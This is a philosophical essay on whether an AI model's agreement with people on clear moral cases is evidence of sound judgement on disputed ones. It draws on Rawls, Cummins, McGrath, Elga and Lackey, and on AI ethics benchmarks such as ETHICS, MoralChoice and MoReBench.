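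Rawls then set conditions for which judgements to count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have heard all sides, and must feel certain. The case should involve a real conflict and preferably not be especially difficult. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a principle, because that verdict couldn't test the principle. Finally, other competent judges must agree. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls discards all their judgements on the case, much as benchmark builders delete disputed items.

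Rawls looks for a small set of principles that would reproduce all the remaining judgements, and hopes to use those principles where people disagree. He assumes that people can know right from wrong, as they can know true from false. To justify applying the principles to disputed cases, he presumes that if reasonable moral principles exist, principles that match the verdicts of many competent people on many kinds of case should at least come close to the reasonable ones, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. But a prejudice shared by all the competent judges of an era would not cancel out, and the principles would reproduce it.

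Rawls thought a principle should do more than match the clear cases. It should also win acceptance in open discussion, and it should sometimes lead people to give up a judgement they had felt sure of. For instance, people who blame someone for an unavoidable character trait often withdraw the blame when they see that it conflicts with a principle they accept. Above all, a principle should resolve existing disputes, such as the long one about punishment, in ways that nearly all competent judges come to accept.

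Rawls compares this last test to a scientific theory's ability to predict unknown facts. Scientists check such predictions by observation, but Rawls checks a principle by whether the judges come to agree. If they do, the dispute is over, and if they don't, the principle hasn't passed, however well it matches the clear cases. His procedure therefore doesn't justify declaring an answer to a question on which competent people still disagree. He illustrates his own principles with the Inquisition, whose injustice was no longer in dispute. It punished heretics on the ground that they led others to damnation. One of his principles allows one person's claim to override another's only if there is good evidence that the two interfere. The Inquisition had no such evidence, so by this principle it was unjust.

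Two moral principles can agree on clear cases but disagree on a disputed one. Suppose one principle permits any activity expected to save more lives than it takes. A second adds that no one may impose a risk of catastrophe on people who haven't agreed to it. Both permit a well-tested voluntary vaccine and forbid drunk driving, so testing an AI on even a thousand cases like these wouldn't show which principle it follows. But if research on dangerous viruses would probably save 100,000 lives and kill 10,000 people who hadn't agreed to the risk, the first principle permits it and the second forbids it.

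### Can anyone calibrate an intuition?

Rawls later developed his procedure into reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements to each other until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) argues that it has the same form as ordinary science, which finds a pattern in what people know and projects it onto what they don't. How far to trust the projection depends on how sure people are of their observations and of having found the right pattern.

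Scientists can calibrate an instrument by testing it on something they already know about. Cummins thinks moral and philosophical intuitions can't usefully be calibrated this way, because the test would require answers that don't come from anyone's intuition, including an expert's. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, quotes Cummins's conclusion that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". A complete theory of justice would provide such answers, but anyone who had one could consult it directly.

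Cummins also rejects tests that use only cases on which everyone agrees, because we learn nothing by testing someone we already know agrees with us. This objection is weaker for an AI, since we don't know beforehand whether a new model will share people's judgements about clear cases. But passing shows only that the model judges these cases as people do, so Cummins's doubt about people's own intuitions applies to the model as well.

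Irikefe replies that Cummins's standard would rule out relying on eyesight. An optician tests a patient's vision with a chart, but the optician reads the chart by eye, and the chain of checks must end with eyes that nobody has tested. One could answer that touch can check sight, whereas philosophers have no second sense to check their intuitions. Irikefe objects that touch is also uncalibrated, so relying on it fails Cummins's standard too. The standard does look too strict, but sight and touch rarely make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is evidence that both are right in a way that agreement between intuitions may not be.

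Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues propose a more modest standard in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012). They think it can be enough to verify an instrument on part of its range if a theory of how it works explains why it should work similarly on the rest. They concluded that philosophers had no good way of doing this yet for intuitions, though they might in future. Everyday intuitions are fairly trustworthy, but there was no theory to justify extending that trust to philosophical cases. Expert intuitions had a candidate theory, but nobody had verified the intuitions themselves.

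Irikefe thinks such a theory exists. On this view, people judge a philosopher's invented example with the same ability they use to decide whether a neighbour has been cruel, so the reliability of everyday judgement should carry over to examples that could easily happen in the world as it is. These include winning a lottery, which is improbable, but not a person splitting into two. As support, Irikefe cites a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues. Participants considered dilemmas such as pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save several others, and also rated ordinary misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account by $3,000 a year. People who were more lenient about the misconduct tended to be more willing to sacrifice the stranger, with a correlation of 0.25.

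This is evidence that people's answers to clear and disputed cases are related, but a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The correlation also doesn't show which answer to the footbridge case is right. Abortion easily passes Irikefe's test because it happens every day, yet people still disagree about it, so everyday judgement isn't necessarily reliable on realistic cases. For language models, even the theoretical support for this inference is missing, because a model's agreement with people about cruelty may come from imitating what they write.

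### Weather forecasters, cobblers and moral experts

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, believes that moral questions have objectively correct answers. She sees nothing wrong in principle with taking a better judge's word for them, but thinks it is difficult to find the better judge. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she says that people can rate a weather app by going outside, and a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last, without knowing any meteorology or shoemaking. But to decide whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, is the better guide to ethics, they have to use their own moral judgement, so people with bad judgement will choose experts who share it.

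An argument for deferring to AI that Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the Track Record Argument is weaker in ethics because it needs a record of who was right, and ethics has no undisputed one. When a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats always guess green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green only 75% of the time, so they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Defenders of the argument conclude that anyone who finds a more reliable judge should follow that judge every time, without mixing in their own opinion.

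Lackey rejects total deference for another reason. Someone who deferred totally to a pastor would have to believe the pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men, whatever the evidence against it. Clear cases are therefore useful even after someone has chosen an adviser, because a wrong answer to one is a reason to stop listening to that adviser.

McGrath thinks people get some feedback on their moral judgements. Unrest in a society is some evidence that it is unjust. And if two friends often disagree, and one usually comes to share the other's view after reflection, the one who changes their mind has reason to trust the other on the questions they still dispute. An AI could build a similar record if users noted their disagreements with it and reconsidered them a year later. But users might change their minds because the AI is persuasive, so the record would be better evidence of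 its judgement if they reflected without its help.

A record of anticipating later moral views might also be evidence of good judgement. Jeremy Bentham argued for taking animals' suffering seriously, and John Stuart Mill for women's rights, long before most people agreed. McGrath accepts that this counts in favour of utilitarianism, which both men held, though she would want to compare the records of other theories. Researchers could run a similar test on a model trained only on old text, such as the one from 1913, by asking it about moral views that have since changed and seeing whether it anticipates the change. A success would be interesting, but it would be measured against present-day opinion. Doctors changed their minds about ulcers after finding a bacterium that causes many of them, whereas nothing comparable confirms that the moral views of 2026 are better than those of 1913.

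McGrath originally drew the sceptical conclusion that, on hotly disputed moral questions, people have no more reason to suspect error in their opponents than in themselves. Sherman (2014) points out in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that if everyone's moral judgement is equally credible in this way, the majority is probably right. Sherman would then have to become confident that human cloning is wrong because a large majority of Americans told Gallup so. Counting opinions from around the world, or from past centuries, could cast doubt on the equality of women. An AI that gave equal weight to every opinion in its training text would have the same problem.

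Sherman replies that some opinions deserve less weight for reasons that don't depend on the disputed question. McGrath grants that arguments can rest on plain fallacies, and that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' judgement. But she asks whether there is any current dispute in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively argues that the disputes over same-sex marriage and the equality of women are examples.

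### When the test questions are also disputed

Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) explains why it is so hard to rate an opponent fairly. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, each should think the other just as likely to be right. They can rate each other on schooling and past calculations, which don't depend on the answer to this one.

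Elga contrasts this with the case of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either. Elga thinks this is reasonable, and that it explains why people needn't give up every controversial opinion when an intelligent friend disagrees.

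The same reasoning makes it hard to certify an AI, because questions close enough to a dispute to be informative tend to be disputed themselves. Suppose Ann and Beth take opposite sides on 20 questions closely related to abortion, and each uses them to test the AI. If it agrees with Ann on 16, she gives it 80% and Beth gives it 20%. They could agree on a test about torture and theft, but the AI would probably get full marks on that whatever its view of abortion.

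A developer can't show that a model is a better moral judge than people by listing the cases in which it disagrees with them. If a user disagreed with an AI about 100 moral cases and assumed each time that she was 70% likely to be right, she would conclude that the AI had made about 70 of the 100 mistakes and that she was the better judge. But she would have learned only that they disagreed. Elga considers this reasoning absurd, whether it leads people to give their own judgement too much weight or too little.

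### What clear cases can rule out

Even so, clear cases can eliminate bad procedures. In Rawls's method, failing to reproduce even one considered judgement counts against a principle. If a model approves of torture for amusement, its moral judgement is unreliable. As on factual questions, a tester learns more from failure than from success.

Clear cases rule out principles less decisively in ethics, though, because people can give up the judgement instead of the principle. The best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it seems to require a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath imagines a utilitarian replying that the theory has been ahead of public opinion before and is ahead of it again. Rawls's tests leave room for that reply, but a benchmark with a fixed answer key would penalise a model for a moral insight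 in the same way as for a mistake.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) tried to find out whether adjusting principles and judgements to each other improves the judgements. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, they built a formal model of an agent with a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. In computer simulations, adjusting the two to each other could improve the commitments. This gives the method some support, but the researchers decided what counted as an improvement, which nobody can do in a real moral dispute.

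Testers can also measure skills that good moral judgement needs. Peter Singer's list of what makes a moral expert includes avoiding and detecting fallacies, knowing the main ethical theories, understanding moral concepts and being well informed about the facts. A tester could plant the same fallacy in an argument for abortion rights and in one against them, and check whether the model spots it equally often in both. Ann and Beth would both accept the answer key for that test.

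Evaluators can also test models on what Lackey, following Alvin Goldman, calls secondary questions. If the primary question is whether abortion is wrong, the secondary questions concern the arguments and evidence about it, and people agree on those far more. Most people accept, for example, that the rights of the mother, the status of the fetus and the extent of our obligations to dependents are all relevant. A model that left one of these out would be a poor adviser.

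McGrath accepts that Singer's criteria matter but denies that they are enough. She says that an undergraduate who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet them, and that professors who meet them to the highest degree still disagree with one another about everything. A model could likewise catch every fallacy on both sides and still reach the wrong conclusion because its starting values were mistaken. Failing the test is still a reason to discount a model, and Sherman proposes discounting some human opinions in the same way.

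### Tests of AI on clear and ambiguous dilemmas

Early tests of AI on moral questions used cases on which people agreed, as Rawls had. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Some of the longer scenarios came from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers kept only posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed. The test could show whether a model had learned ordinary moral opinion, which was an achievement for models of the time, but by design it included almost no cases that divide people.

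MoralChoice, published by Nino Scherrer and colleagues in 2023, tested 28 language models on 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian on the road, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. The researchers also varied the wording of the questions. In the clear scenarios, most models chose the action that common sense favours. In the ambiguous ones, most expressed uncertainty, but some had clear preferences, and the commercial models tended to agree with one another.

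So a model's good behaviour in the clear scenarios didn't indicate whether it would take a side in the others, and the commercial models' agreement didn't show that the side they took was right. These models are several generations old, and the newer experiments on political neutrality suggest that a model's apparent uncertainty also depends on the task.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophy also has non-moral disputes that, like moral ones, no observation will settle. One concerns Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a very reliable predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

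Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so they should take only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, they should consider only what their action can cause. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way, so they should take both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured one.

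Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote a set of questions about problems of this kind, which matter for AI because two copies of a model that deal with each other can predict each other's choices well. The set contains capability questions, which have undisputed answers, and attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree. A capability question might ask what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, while an attitude question might ask which choice is rational. The researchers tested models from several companies and compared each model's score on the capability questions with its leaning on the attitude questions.

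Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. Attitudes varied considerably between models but were fairly consistent across different types of question, so they weren't just noise. Few other experiments have directly measured how competence on settled questions relates to opinions on contested ones in the same subject.

The better reasoners may prefer evidential decision theory because it is right, but the result has other possible explanations. More capable models may have absorbed more of the online discussion of the puzzle, which may favour taking one box even though professional philosophers don't. Developers may also have trained these models more thoroughly to be cooperative, and evidential reasoning often favours cooperation between similar agents.

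Drawing on Rawls's procedure, researchers could ask the more capable models for their arguments and show these arguments to decision theorists who favour taking both boxes. If the arguments changed many of the theorists' minds, that would be better evidence than the correlation. If the theorists had already answered every argument, the models' preference would add little to the debate.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

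Some researchers score how a model reaches a moral verdict, without deciding which verdict is correct. For the MoReBench test, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 moral scenarios, with more than 23,000 criteria that experts thought good reasoning should meet, such as identifying the relevant considerations, weighing them and giving usable advice. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict their MoReBench scores. Skill on settled technical questions may therefore not carry over to moral reasoning, even when the test does not judge which moral conclusions are right.

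Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes scoring how a model's advice changes as the situation does. The model should reconsider its recommendation if an audit reveals a new risk, but not if the user merely repeats a request more insistently. It gets credit for keeping its recommendation only if its earlier answer was acceptable. Raters also score each answer from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. For example, a model might advise an organisation to publish a corrected set of statistics because an audit has resolved the only known risk. This advice scores 4 for its use of evidence if it adds that any new finding would reopen the question, and 3 if it leaves out that caveat when the scenario calls for it.

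Piran's method needs an answer key. A six-person panel of subject specialists, people affected by the decision and ethics reviewers proposes the acceptable answers, and a second team looks for faults in them. When reasonable assumptions lead to different verdicts, a scenario has several keys, and the model gets a separate score on each. This splits a contested question into several that can be scored, such as what to recommend if privacy comes first and what to recommend if public health does. The scores can't show which assumption to adopt, which is often what people disagree about.

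The method is still a proposal, and Piran leaves open whether models with high scores make better decisions in practice. A simplified simulation suggests that testing this would take many different models. A study of eight model families would have about a 51% chance of detecting a modest improvement in predicting outcomes, and a study of twelve would have about a 74% chance.

Process scores can also favour one moral view. A model that weighs everyone's interests will do well on most rubrics, but someone who believes that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences may refuse to weigh those interests and would lose marks. Rawls faced the same problem when he defined competent judges, and tried to use only traits that experience shows are connected with finding things out, such as knowledge and openness to evidence. A rubric limited to those traits would be fairer, but would distinguish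 between fewer models.

### If moral questions have true answers, and if they don't

If moral questions have true answers, as McGrath believes, a model can be right or wrong about abortion, and its record on clear cases can be evidence of which is more likely. But this inference depends on an assumption about why the model gets clear cases right. A model with some ability to recognise moral reasons should keep some of that ability on hard cases, whereas one that repeats common opinion has no common opinion to repeat when people are divided.

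On this view, agreement between models on a moral dispute would be useful evidence if the models had learned from different texts in different ways, and if people on both sides found their reasons convincing. One explanation would then be that the models reached the same conclusion because it was true. Current models are too similar for their agreement to be strong evidence.

If a moral claim is true only relative to someone's values, then a model has no general accuracy on moral disputes to predict. Its score on clear cases is still a useful measure of how far it shares the values that most people hold. For a particular user, a good answer is one that follows from that user's values. Ann and Beth may agree about every clear case and still need different answers about abortion, so a tester would have to check the model against each person's judgements separately. McGrath notes that on this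 view it would be odd to adopt someone else's moral opinion, much as it would be odd to like a food because a friend does. It would still make sense to ask a model what one's own principles imply.

Some philosophers, such as Korsgaard, hold a view between these two. They think that there are correct answers, but that these come from a procedure people can carry out well or badly. One such procedure is to ask whether everyone could act on the same principle. Breaking promises whenever it is convenient fails this test, because promises would mean nothing if everybody did so. In the interview, McGrath observes that some people would be better at this kind of reasoning than others, so there could still be experts. If Korsgaard is right, scoring a model on how well it carries out the procedure comes close to scoring it on moral truth, but philosophers would first have to agree on the procedure.
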